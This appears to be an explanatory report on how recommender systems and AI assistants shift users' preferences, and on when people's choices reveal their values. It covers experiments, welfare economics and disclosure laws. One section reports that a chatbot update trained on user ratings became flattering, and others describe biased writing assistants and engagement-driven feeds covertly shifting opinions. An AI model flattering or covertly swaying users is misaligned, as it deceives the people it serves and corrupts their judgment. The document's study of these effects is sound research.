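| One set of preferences chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it, and satisfying it can still change the person |
| Every set of preferences they could come to have, at least as well as inaction would | Sometimes only inaction qualifies |

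The last objective is the most cautious attempt to allow good influence. It would let a maths tutor change a pupil, provided that the pupil's current self and every possible future self would judge the tutoring no worse than having no tutor. It permits no influence on Bob, because his possible selves disagree about conspiracy theories. That seems right for Bob, but many worthwhile changes, such as giving up smoking, also look bad to the person's earlier self.

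### Estimating the change in advance

The 2022 paper proposes a way for a company to predict how a new recommender would change its users before releasing it. It uses only records of what users saw and what they chose:

1. The company trains a neural network to predict each user's next choice. The network first has to estimate the user's current preferences, and a noisy-choice formula then turns these into a prediction. It never observes the preferences directly, so it learns to produce ones that would explain the choices.
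2. The company simulates a user with the new recommender. The recommender offers a list, the network predicts a choice, and the company adds that choice to the user's history.
3. Repeating the second step many times gives a forecast of how preferences would develop.

The company then needs to decide which changes to worry about. Carroll and colleagues suggest naming changes that seem safe and measuring how far the forecast departs from them. For each item a user chooses, they compare its value under the preferences the user would have with the new recommender to its value under the safe preferences. If a chess video would be worth 8 to a viewer after ten weeks with the app but only 3 under the safe preferences, that choice adds 5 to the distance.

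One approach trains a recommender to pick items that score well by the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would develop if they saw random recommendations. Changes under random recommendations are called natural preference shifts.

#### The simulated results

The researchers tested this on simulated users because they couldn't directly observe real people's true preferences. They trained the network on 7,500 histories, each ten steps long. They used a model from economics to make the simulated users' preferences drift towards ones the recommender could satisfy more easily. They also made the choices of users with certain preferences more predictable, so a recommender could gain by shifting users towards those preferences.

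The table shows average totals per user, for recommenders trained with full access to the simulated users:

| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Plans ahead, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

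The ordinary recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing things that had negative value by their original preferences. With the penalty, engagement fell by about 30%. The paper describes this drop as slight, though a company that depends on advertising revenue would probably disagree.

The penalised recommender was trained to maximise this sum, so its higher score is unsurprising. More usefully, the method still worked when the team trained the recommender only on users simulated by the network. That version scored 15.52 with the "real" users, compared with 3.36 for an unpenalised recommender trained in the same way. The network overestimated the unpenalised recommender's score, at 7.17, but still ranked the two correctly.

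The whole test took place in a setting where influence was profitable and the researchers knew roughly how people choose, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. With real users, the method would also have the problems of the noisy-choice model. If the company is wrong about which options a person noticed, it may wrongly conclude that the person's tastes have changed.

### Compared with what?

The random recommender is the weakest part of the method. Carroll and colleagues would like to know how a person's preferences would develop with access to all content and the ability to process it. Nobody can observe that, so they use random lists instead, which at least remove the recommender's control over what people see.

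A random feed isn't especially natural, because it reflects whatever is in the catalogue. If half of the videos on an app are about football, about half of the feed will be too. And without the app, the viewer might have read a novel or called her sister.

The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured influence. In the chess experiment, personalisation raised interest by 20 points compared with an app that didn't personalise. Suppose the viewers had many friends who posted about chess, and a chronological feed of those friends' posts would have brought them to 45% on the test videos. Compared with that feed, personalisation raised interest by only 5 points. Both figures are correct, and we can't tell from the data which one to treat as the system's influence.

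The 2024 paper replaces the random feed with a policy of doing nothing, which is easier to reason about but no easier to observe. Carroll and colleagues admit it is hard to say what doing nothing would mean in practice. A feed has to show something, even if only the newest post.

Even a perfect baseline would show that a system had changed someone, but not whether the change was bad. People often use software because they want to change. Someone who starts using a classical music app may hope to develop a taste for opera, and a system that penalised every departure from their natural preferences would hinder them.

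### Preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin therefore argue that causal analysis isn't enough and a recommender also has to learn people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. A person can enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and be unhappy about it. One of the researchers dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, because of all the food they are missing. A recommender that gradually led this person to like mushrooms would change their preferences in a way they welcome.

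People can also care about how their preferences change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) call such concerns preference-change preferences in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. The researcher might be glad to learn to like mushrooms by trying good recipes, but object to an app that produced the same change by hiding every recipe without mushrooms.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could tell people what effect an item is likely to have and ask whether they are comfortable with it, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also show users what it has inferred about them. If it concludes that someone likes 1970s musicals, that person could say whether this fits how they see themselves, and if it doesn't, the system could treat the musicals as an anomaly.

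This is a better test than the random feed because it can distinguish the opera lover from Bob. It is also harder to carry out. A company can ask people for their meta-preferences, but people may give the respectable answer, as they might when dividing coins between news sources. If the company infers meta-preferences from behaviour instead, the three explanations for the chess clicks apply to them too. Someone who now approves of their interest in chess may always have wanted such a hobby, or the app may have taught them to approve.

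Ashton and Franklin accept that a recommender could target meta-preferences too. They think these are more stable than ordinary preferences, but leave open how easily a system could shift them. It is also unclear how much weight meta-preferences should have. Franklin and colleagues say a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, someone who loves detective novels but mildly wishes they didn't may still want to read one tonight.

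### Ratings that follow the prediction

The oldest experiments on whether software changes what people want concern ratings. *Is seeing believing?* (2003) tested how users rate an item when a recommender shows them its predicted rating at the same time. Users tended to rate towards the prediction, whether or not it was accurate. They could also detect systems that manipulated the predictions, so this kind of influence doesn't always go unnoticed.

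*Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments. In two of them, people who had seen a rating that supposedly came from a recommender rated a television programme immediately after watching it. Their ratings shifted towards the one they had seen, even though they could have relied on their own fresh impression. The effect was linear, meaning that a prediction twice as far off moved people's ratings about twice as much. It also depended on how reliable people thought the system was. This gives some reason to hope that a credible warning would help, but it isn't a direct test of one.

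This kind of influence can make a recommender seem more accurate than it is. Suppose someone would have given a programme three stars, the system predicts four, and the prediction moves their rating 30% of the way towards four. They rate it 3.3. The system records an error of 0.7 stars when its real error was 1, and it then trains on a rating that its own prediction influenced.

The rating can shift even if the person didn't enjoy the programme more. *Reducing Recommender System Biases* (Adomavicius et al., 2019) compared seven ways of displaying recommendations that the researchers had made too high or too low. Graphical displays produced less bias than numbers, but none of the designs removed it. The paper attributes part of the effect to the similar scales used for the recommendation and the person's rating. Someone who has just seen "4.5" may have that number in mind when rating. Since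 this isn't the only cause, some of the shift may still reflect a real change in how much people liked what they saw.

An AI can also influence people who know they are seeing its answers. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. They then saw the answer of an AI, which the researchers had told them was an algorithm trained for the task, and could change their own. They changed it on about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them and on 0.3% of those where it agreed. The experiment measured judgments of faces rather than preferences.

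### Writing assistants with opinions

Stronger evidence comes from a study of software that suggests how to finish a sentence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others got suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

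People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and people whose assistant opposed it were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Convenience explains some of this effect, since people who finished quickly followed the assistant most. But those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences still leaned towards its view, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions.

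In a survey afterwards, 45% of participants with the positive assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The positive assistant shifted answers by 0.22 standard deviations and the negative one by 0.19. These effects are small by the usual conventions, but they came from a writing task that took a few minutes.

Few participants noticed that they were being influenced. Only 10% of those who probably already agreed with the assistant thought its suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. But those who disagreed were less likely to say that it had affected their argument, at about 20% compared with 34%.

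At the end, the researchers also asked participants what they had thought before they started writing. The assistant had affected even these answers, by about 14% of a standard deviation. A company that tries to detect influence by asking users whether their views have changed may therefore miss some of it, because some users may misremember what they used to think.

#### Did a warning help?

Jakesch and colleagues didn't test a warning, but several of them later joined Sterling Williams-Ceci for two experiments with 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools, some with an assistant that favoured the tests. The opinions of those who had the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's on a five-point scale than those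 of the control group.

Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing. Their opinions shifted less than those of people who wrote with the assistant, so the arguments can't fully explain the effect. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of assistant users who accepted none of the suggested words. They may differ from the rest in other ways, but the result suggests that rejecting the assistant's suggestions gives little protection.

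In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before asking them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who wrote with a biased assistant moved towards its position, while the control group didn't move. Measuring opinions beforehand avoided relying on people's memory of them, and the control group makes it unlikely that the shift would have happened anyway.

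The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they began and told others immediately after they finished. Neither approach reduced the shift. Most participants thought the suggestions were reasonable and denied that the assistant had influenced them.

In the experiment with sponsored books, a warning and labels next to the books slightly weakened the effect of the promotion. Williams-Ceci wonders whether people need something similar while they are writing, but nobody knows yet whether that would work better. If people infer their opinions from what they have just written, a warning about the AI may not help, because by then the words feel like their own.

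None of these experiments shows that the change lasts. People took the surveys soon after writing, so the assistants may have changed what they said that day more than what they care about. Repeated use could make the effect stronger, or people could get used to the suggestions and stop noticing them.

### Experiments on real feeds

Feeds have been harder to study, because outsiders can't usually control them. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) reordered posts on X without the company's help. For ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign, they moved posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people who had agreed to take part. This changed how warmly people felt about the other party by about two points on a 100-point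 scale.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the chess experiment. The researchers randomly assigned American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards more conservative positions on several issues, including the war in Ukraine. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect.

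One reason for the difference seems to be that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. A learner examining these accounts later would see people choosing to keep reading conservative activists on a feed with no algorithm. It could easily conclude that they already had this preference before the algorithm influenced them.

The participants could tell whether they were using the algorithmic feed, so knowing about the selection didn't prevent the change. Neither experiment tested whether a warning about the likely effect would have prevented it.

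### Chatbots that learned to flatter

A chatbot trained on people's ratings can also learn to change how people judge it. Carroll and colleagues point out that people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have affected their judgment. This training resembles the second objective in their table, which counts only a person's final preferences. An answer can earn a good rating by being useful, but also by flattering the reader, sounding authoritative or omitting awkward information.

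OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because the model had become too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened another signal that had been limiting the flattery. Before the release, the small number of users who tried the new version had seemed to like it.

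Suppose someone shows a chatbot a weak business plan, and the chatbot praises it and gets a thumbs up. The person may have wanted praise all along, in which case the rating reveals a real preference, though perhaps one they wouldn't endorse. Or they may have wanted an honest opinion and given the same thumbs up because the chatbot convinced them that the plan is good, so they think they got what they asked for.

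Many users noticed the flattery in 2025 because it was extreme. Milder flattery would be harder to detect, especially for people inclined to agree with it. Participants in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment were least likely to notice the assistant's bias when it matched their own views.

### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue in *Online Manipulation* (2018) that manipulation is hidden influence. Someone who persuades you gives you reasons, and someone who threatens you changes your options, but in both cases you know what they are doing and can decide how to respond. A manipulator affects your decision without your knowing, so you can't take the influence into account. On this view, the secretly biased writing assistant is a clear case of manipulation, and telling people about the bias should remove much of the manipulation.

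Ashton and Franklin reject this requirement, siding with the philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar. They hold that people can be manipulated even if they are aware of it and know how it works. For example, a man who sulks every time his partner goes out with friends isn't hiding anything, and his partner may understand what he is doing and stay at home anyway.

The writing experiments seem to support the objection. People who knew about the assistant's bias shifted as much as people who didn't, and it would be odd if the same suggestions with the same effect were manipulative for one group and harmless for the other. Defenders of the hiddenness view can answer that the warning revealed only the bias, and that participants still didn't notice it influencing them as they wrote, so the part that mattered may have stayed hidden. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the requirement much harder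 for a company to meet, because a notice that an assistant may be biased wouldn't be enough.

Another approach is to ask how the influence works. Franklin and colleagues cite Cass Sunstein's proposal that influence is manipulative when it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. This can explain why the man's sulking is manipulative, since it gives his partner no good reason to stay at home. It also explains why secrecy often makes things worse, because people can't reflect on an influence they don't know about.

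Ashton and Franklin also suggest that manipulation is a deliberate change made by an outside party without the person's permission. By that definition, a feed that turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist as a side effect of maximising engagement may not be manipulating him, at least until somebody at the company learns what it is doing and leaves it running. But the distinction doesn't matter for learning what Bob wants, because his clicks on conspiracy theories are equally poor evidence of what he wanted before, whether the company changed him on purpose or by accident.

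## Which choices count as evidence of a person's values

Bob's clicks on conspiracy theories are poor evidence of what he wanted before he saw any. Most cases are less clear, so a learner needs a standard for which choices count as evidence. Economists have looked for one because the ordinary theory of revealed preference can't account for people often choosing differently when nothing they care about has changed.

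### Choices that never reverse

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a way to keep whatever is consistent in a person's choices. They describe each situation by its set of options, X, and an ancillary condition, d. An ancillary condition is a feature that may affect the choice but shouldn't count when someone else decides on the person's behalf, such as the order of a list or a default setting. A person unambiguously chooses x over y if they never choose y when x is available. In symbols:

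x P* y if the person does not choose y in any situation (X, d) where X contains both x and y

Suppose a news app shows a reader an article about a flood and another about a celebrity wedding, and she opens whichever is at the top. Once the app has shown them in both orders, she has chosen each article while the other was available, so the criterion doesn't rank them.

The noisy-choice model would rank the two articles. Suppose the app puts the wedding first nine times out of ten and doesn't correct for position bias. Its log will contain nine clicks on the wedding for every click on the flood. With β at 1, the model would estimate that she values the wedding ln 9, or about 2.2, more than the flood, although that number reflects only how often the app put each article first.

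The unambiguous-choice criterion can still rank other articles. If the app adds a third article, about tax reform, and she never opens it, whatever the order of the articles, she unambiguously chooses both the flood and the wedding over tax reform.

These rankings also can't form a cycle. Suppose she unambiguously chose a over b, b over c and c over a, and the app then offered her all three. She couldn't choose b because a is available, c because b is available, or a because c is available. She would have to choose nothing, but Bernheim and Rangel assume that people always choose something.

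They also prove that no criterion can rank more pairs than P* without overruling some choice. If another criterion puts x above y and P* doesn't, the person must have chosen y in some situation where x was available, and that choice would be a mistake under the other criterion.

But "never" is a hard condition to meet on a platform that records millions of taps. If the reader opens the tax article once by accident, the criterion no longer ranks it below the others. The app could ignore rare exceptions, but Bernheim and Rangel point out that a rare condition may be the one in which people decide best. If the app usually shows her only headlines but occasionally shows full summaries, the few choices she makes after reading the summaries may be the better evidence.

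### Setting aside suspect choices

Leaving a situation out of the analysis can add rankings but never removes any, because there are fewer chances for a choice to reverse. Bernheim and Rangel would leave out situations in which the person misunderstands what the options are, perhaps because they noticed only a few of them. For instance, someone might choose x when they hear the options described, and y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, we should trust the choice of x, because the person probably couldn't read the written part.

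In the news app, eye-tracking might show that the reader never looks at the second headline. The app could then show her the two headlines side by side, in positions that don't favour either, and check that she looks at both:

| Situation | Her choice | Did she look at both headlines? |
|---|---|---|
| List with the flood first | Flood | No |
| List with the wedding first | Wedding | No |
| Side by side | Flood | Yes |

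Taken together, these three choices give no ranking. Without the two lists, she unambiguously chooses the flood over the wedding.

The clicks alone couldn't justify leaving out the lists. If the eye-tracking had shown that she read both headlines every time and still followed the order, there would have been no such reason to drop those choices, and the articles would have stayed unranked.

### When a false belief matters

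In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), Bernheim turned this idea into a test for mistaken choices. A choice is a mistake if it meets two conditions:

1. The person has a picture of the options, or of what they lead to, that conflicts with the information available to them. Bernheim calls this characterization failure.
2. Without that failure, they would choose a different option from the same set.

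In Bernheim's example, Norma chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She looked inside both earlier but misremembers the pears as bananas, which she prefers to apples, so she picks the yellow box. This is characterization failure, but she may also prefer pears to apples, so her choice is a mistake only if she would take the red box after looking again.

The second condition is the important one for people who don't know that software selected their options. They lack a true belief about where the options came from, but this spoils a choice only if it leads them to believe something false that matters to the choice. Consider a cook who picks lentil soup over leek soup in a recipe app:

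- She doesn't know that software picked these two recipes from thousands. She knows what lentils and leeks taste like, though, and would choose the same way if she knew. Her choice is good evidence that she prefers lentil soup to leek soup.
- She thinks that these are the only soups in the app, and she would have searched for tomato soup if she had known there were more. She may still prefer lentil to leek, but her decision not to search was a mistake.
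- She thinks that the app puts the recipe with the best reviews first, and she picks lentil for that reason. In fact, the app puts first whatever she is most likely to tap. If she would otherwise have picked leek, even the comparison between the two soups is unreliable.

Not knowing about the AI's influence can therefore invalidate one conclusion drawn from a person's choice but not another. A learner can often rely on the cook's choice between two soups to infer which she prefers, but it should be much more careful about inferring that she is happy with what the app offers. Similarly, a shopper who buys shoes without knowing that the price is personalised still shows that the shoes are worth that much to them, unless they took the price as a sign of quality.

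#### What counts as available information

Applying Bernheim's definition to feeds raises a problem, because the definition compares a person's beliefs with the information available to them. If a platform hides its selection entirely, a user who thinks the feed is complete may be reasoning sensibly from all the information they could have had. Under a literal reading of the definition, that belief is not a characterization failure. If the platform then mentions the selection on a help page that nobody reads, the same belief counts as one.

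That can't be the right result for a learner, because hiding the selection doesn't make people's choices better evidence of what they value. Bernheim also says that we should defer to "correctly informed" judgements, which suggests that the learner should instead check whether the belief is false and whether it affected the choice, regardless of who is to blame for the belief.

#### How to find out

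Bernheim suggests asking people factual questions before they choose, such as what they think the boxes contain. The question about Sarah's post in the 2015 Facebook study did this for feeds. What people say afterwards can also help, but regret alone doesn't show that a choice was a mistake. If Norma opens the yellow box and says she would have been happier with apples, she may have changed her mind. If she says she forgot about the pears and would otherwise have picked the red box, we know what mistake she made. Similarly, a platform learns less from "I wish I hadn't watched that" than from "I thought that was everything my friends had posted."

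If people choose differently after a notice, that doesn't show their earlier choices were mistakes. Bernheim criticizes a 2009 study by Chetty, Looney and Kroft on these grounds. They found that shoppers bought less when price tags included sales tax, and they treated purchases made without the tax on the tag as mistakes. But their own survey showed that shoppers knew about the tax. The new tags may have corrected a misunderstanding at the moment of purchase or made people think about handing money to the government. A notice on a feed could likewise correct a false belief or just make people suspicious.

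The experiment with sponsored books shows how hard the second condition is to check. Most people who had wanted to keep their book still wanted to after learning which books were sponsored, but their only alternative was a dollar, so the hidden promotion may have mattered more than this result suggests. To find out how many had made a mistake in Bernheim's sense, the researchers would have had to let them choose again from the whole catalogue.

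A cleaner method is to offer people the same thing in two forms. Bernheim describes an experiment with Ambuehl and Lusardi that does this for investments. For example, $10 that grows by 6% a day for 15 days, compounded daily, becomes about $24. Someone who understands this should pay the same for that investment as for a plain promise of $24 in 15 days. If someone would pay $12 for the investment and $18 for the promise, and fails a test on compound interest, the $6 difference is the most they can lose by misunderstanding the offer.

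The researchers then taught some participants about compound interest. Those participants understood it better afterwards and adjusted their valuations in the right direction, but overall their decisions were no better. They had responded to the motivational parts of the lesson and raised their valuations indiscriminately. An explanation of how a feed works could have the same effect, so a platform shouldn't assume that people's choices become reliable evidence once it has explained the feed to them.

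### Does this require a hidden rational self?

The economist Robert Sugden thinks that corrections of this kind rest on a false picture of the mind. In his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*, he objects that many economists write as if everyone had an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts them. These economists then try to remove the distortions and recover what the inner agent wants. Thoma (2020) sets out Sugden's objection in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*.

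Sugden argues that psychology gives us no reason to believe in this agent. Shoppers are more likely to pick food at eye level because it gets their attention. If someone buys yoghurt when it is at eye level and cake when the shop swaps them, attention explains both purchases equally well, and neither is more genuine.

Sugden also imagines SuperReasoner, a version of the shopper with perfect reasoning, full information and a strong will. Even SuperReasoner might choose differently in different contexts, because the shopper's concerns about taste, health and cost may not determine how much each should count.

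Sugden also directs this objection at Bernheim and Rangel. They don't assume that people have a complete set of hidden preferences, but they rank options only where choices stay the same across contexts. Sugden asks why those choices should have a special status. The book proposes to stop ranking options altogether and to say that people are better off whenever they have more opportunities. On this view, a feed would improve if it gave people a searchable archive, whatever they did with it. But a platform has to put some article first, and the proposal doesn't help it decide which.

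#### The replies

In 2016, Bernheim rejected the idea of a hidden self and described "true preferences" as fictions that can be useful in models. In a later reply to Sugden, he argued that an incomplete ranking can still be useful because it sets bounds on estimates of how much better or worse off a policy makes people.

Employees in American retirement plans often stay with whatever contribution rate their employer sets as the default, as if changing it were extremely burdensome. Economists disagree about whether to count that apparent burden as real. In a study of these plans, Bernheim and colleagues found that the answer made surprisingly little difference to their conclusions, because the burden falls only on people who change the rate, and those people behave as if it were fairly light.

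Thoma defends Bernheim and Rangel differently. People have desires about the features of things, such as wanting food to be cheap and healthy, and they form preferences between particular options by weighing these desires. If they choose consistently across contexts, their desires probably favour one option clearly. If their choice depends on the context and they haven't misunderstood anything, their desires may be too vague to favour one. In that case, there is no fact about which option serves them better, and it is right not to rank the options. This explanation needs no inner agent, and it fits Sugden's own account of attention.

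Thoma's defence seems successful, but to apply it a platform needs to know why the news reader follows the order of the list. She may not see the second headline, in which case she has missed an option, and a better display could show which article she prefers. Or she may see both and want to be informed and cheered up about equally, so the order decides which one she clicks. Then there is no preference to find, even though her clicks are the same as in the first case.

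People who dislike paternalism usually defer to a person's own judgment about what is good for her, even when she might be wrong. It isn't obvious why they should stop deferring when she is wrong about how to get what she wants, and Thoma leaves this worry open. A cook who learns that the app has more soups might reasonably say that she is happy with her lentils and doesn't want anyone correcting her choices.

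### Informed people can still choose what they don't want

The problems so far come from missing or false information, but Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the impulsive and reflective selves shows that choices can mislead even when people know what the feed is like. In their party example, a host can safely refill an empty bowl if it held salad but may make things worse if it held chips, and the empty bowl doesn't show which food it held.

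The model makes this precise. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q, so it wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. It gets a value of v from each of these. Every item also costs W, which is the value of whatever else the person could be doing. Once the reflective self has had enough, the impulsive self keeps the session going for another p/(1 − p) items, as before. This gives:

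items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1. The table compares a feed with two possible redesigns:

| Feed | Items wanted | Further items | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.8, p = 0.5) | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| More worth seeing (q = 0.875, p = 0.5) | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Harder to put down (q = 0.8, p = 0.8) | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |

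Both redesigns lengthen the session from six items to nine. One makes the user much better off and the other takes away most of the benefit, but a platform that measured only session length would see no difference.

If the platform then makes the feed even harder to put down, sessions keep getting longer until p reaches 5/6. Beyond that point, the net value is negative. The reflective self foresees this and stops opening the app, so use drops from almost ten items a session to none. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may explain why people who delete their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

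Behaviour is sometimes a good guide to what people value. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the most-viewed calculus tutorial might really be the best one. The platform has difficulty telling which of its content is like the tutorial and which is like the chips.

#### Whose wishes count?

The user in this model knows how valuable the feed usually is and how hard it is to leave, so telling them that an algorithm selected the videos wouldn't help. But the conclusion that they watch too much still depends on giving what they want on reflection priority over what they want in the moment.

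Bernheim doubts that we should always favour the self that plans ahead. Perhaps people tend to overthink their plans and are happiest when they live in the moment. Many people regret having worked too much, and economists who side with the planner may be workaholics who want everyone else to be like them.

If someone plans in the morning to watch five videos but watches nine in the evening, their choices conflict, so the unambiguous-choice criterion doesn't rank five against nine. A screen-time limit doesn't resolve the conflict either. Bernheim and Rangel point out that any choice between the morning and evening selves has to happen in advance, when the person isn't feeling the temptation, so it is one more decision by the morning self.

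Evidence that people overlooked an option may settle some cases. In the model, the impulsive self goes on to the next video without considering whether to leave. Someone who does this has a false picture of their options, much like the American tourists in Bernheim's example, who look left in London and step in front of a bus. Bernheim accepts this sort of argument for addictive drugs because there is evidence that they disrupt the brain's ability to predict rewards. A platform would need comparable evidence that viewers overlook the option of leaving. Long sessions aren't enough, since some people just like watching videos.

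### Considered preferences

Considered preferences, as Lazar and colleagues describe them, have to meet a higher standard than Bernheim's test, because they require richer options and self-control as well as adequate information. A cook who learns that software selected her recipes is better informed, but she still hasn't seen the other soups. Even if she then sees them all, she may lack the self-control to stop looking at pictures of cake all evening. Each condition can fail while the others hold, so disclosure alone can't ensure that her taps express considered preferences.

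The standard can also require too much information. Thoma gives the example of someone who, if they knew everything, would no longer want to read or learn. It would be absurd to conclude that they don't want to read now. A news app that chose articles by what its readers would want if they were fully informed would have nothing to show them. The word "adequate" therefore matters, and people can disagree about how much information is adequate.

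Some values don't appear in anyone's choices. Lazar and colleagues mention the wish for public debate that supports democracy. A person can care about this a great deal, but no single click expresses it, and even a feed with more information and better options might give them no way to choose it.

#### What young adults wanted from a feed

Nobody can observe considered preferences directly, but researchers can give people more time and a clearer question than a feed does. Kim and colleagues had participants aged 19 to 24 spend a minute with a mock feed, then gave them ten coins to allocate to different kinds of posts. The researchers counted a news source as high quality if NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets, gave it at least 60 out of 100. A participant showed a gap between the two tasks if they engaged with low-quality news in the feed but gave that kind of post at most one coin.

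The 20 participants also gave interviews of about an hour. Each chose one of three invented people, such as a young conservative, and said which values should guide that person's feed. They then ranked or discarded 15 real Facebook posts and compared the result with a feed that ranked the same posts by their original engagement.

The participants' feeds resembled the engagement ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did. They put trustworthy sources near the top and included about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement ranking did. Participants talked most about balance and accuracy. Eleven mentioned accuracy or trustworthiness, nine wanted informative posts and only five mentioned entertainment.

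These results show what the participants thought a good feed should contain, but are weaker evidence of what they wanted for themselves. The engagement ranking came from other people's reactions, so it doesn't show how far the participants' own behaviour was from their ideals. The coin test does compare each participant's reactions with their own ideals, but the researchers had asked participants to react instinctively to the mock feed and to think about an ideal feed when dividing the coins. Those instructions make some difference between the two likely.

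Participants generally believed that feeds respond to engagement, so ignorance of algorithms doesn't seem to explain the gap. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model better than Bernheim's test.

Four participants produced feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so deliberately, because they were thinking like a social media company. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed, but they didn't know which sources were reliable and ended up choosing posts that grabbed attention. These two had plenty of time and good intentions, but their choices were still a poor guide to their values. Characterization failure can affect what people say they want as well as what they click on.

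Bernheim gives another reason not to trust people's statements automatically. In one example, Norma says at a party that she would be happier with wine, but she chooses soda because she has to drive home. Her honest answer differs from her sensible choice because the question was only about happiness, whereas the choice had to take everything into account. A survey that asks how much someone enjoyed a video could similarly miss their other reasons for watching it.

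### Values that form in the choosing

One of Kim and colleagues' participants pointed out that people might feel liberal on some days and "something else" on others. All the standards so far try to separate good evidence of a person's preferences from bad, but sometimes a person may have no preference until they have to choose.

In the view Bernheim finds most convincing, someone may at the same moment be worried about money, pleased about work, enjoying a glass of wine and annoyed by a mosquito bite, without having an overall feeling that combines these. They combine them only when they have to make a choice or answer a question, and the weight they give each one may depend on what has their attention.

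The news reader may be like this. She cares about the people in the flood and also wants something cheerful after a long day, but she has never compared the two before she opens the app. When the app puts the wedding story first, it influences how she makes up her mind for the first time. She had no existing preference for the flood story that the app could hide, or could change as the app that taught someone to love chess did.

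People's choices still reveal something about their values. On Thoma's account, people start from things they care about, which is why the reader never opens the tax article. A learner could infer that she prefers both of the other articles to that one, without ranking those two.

Where the feed needs a number for how much the reader values something, it could use a range. Bernheim's example is a man with two football tickets who would sell them for somewhere between $50 and $60, depending on how someone presents the decision. If he hasn't misunderstood anything, using the tickets is worth between those two amounts to him. Storing such a range for floods and weddings would let the feed detect when its own ranking was likely to decide what she reads.

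It also becomes harder to tell whether a person's ignorance affected her choice. Bernheim's test depends on what she would have chosen with a correct understanding, but she would form that choice on the spot too, and the wording of the explanation could influence it. Suppose she picks the flood article when the app tells her that it ranks articles by what she is likely to open, but the wedding article when it tells her that it ranks them by what readers like her enjoyed. If both statements are true and she understands them, neither choice is a mistake, and the app has no basis for saying which article she would really have preferred.

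## What disclosure laws require and what disclosure achieves

A news app can describe its ranking in several true ways, and lawmakers increasingly decide what it must tell people. Disclosure means telling people, usually because a law requires it, that an algorithm is being used, what its choices are based on and what data it uses.

In the United States, the newest rules are about prices. The *Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) sets out what businesses should tell buyers when a price depends on personal data. The Commission (FTC) enforces federal consumer protection law. New York State's *Section 349-A* (2025) imposes a similar duty. The European Union (EU) and China have rules on recommendations, and the EU also has rules for chatbots and some AI-generated content.

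| Rule | What the company must tell people | Where or when | What people might otherwise not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC proposal | That it personalised the price, on what basis and with which types of data | Clearly and conspicuously, if buyers expect one price for everyone | That software selected the price and learned from their data |
| New York's pricing law | That an algorithm set the price using their personal data | On or near the price | The same, but without the basis or the types of data |
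| EU Digital Services Act, Article 27 | The main criteria behind its recommendations | In its terms and conditions | That software selects what they see |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | That they are dealing with an AI system or looking at a deepfake | By the first interaction or exposure | That an AI is involved at all |
| China's rules on algorithmic recommendation | That it uses an algorithm, and roughly how the algorithm works | Prominently | That software selects what they see |

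None of these rules requires a company to warn people that its software may change what they want. The EU's AI Act bans some of that influence. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that materially distort people's behaviour through manipulative or deceptive techniques, if this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

### The FTC's proposal on personalised prices

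The FTC published its proposal on 19 August 2026 and asked for comments. The proposal covers prices that depend on data about the individual buyer, such as an estimate of how much that person would pay or how likely they are to compare prices. If buyers reasonably expect everyone to see the same price, the FTC wants businesses to disclose that the price is personalised, the basis for personalising it and the types of data they used.

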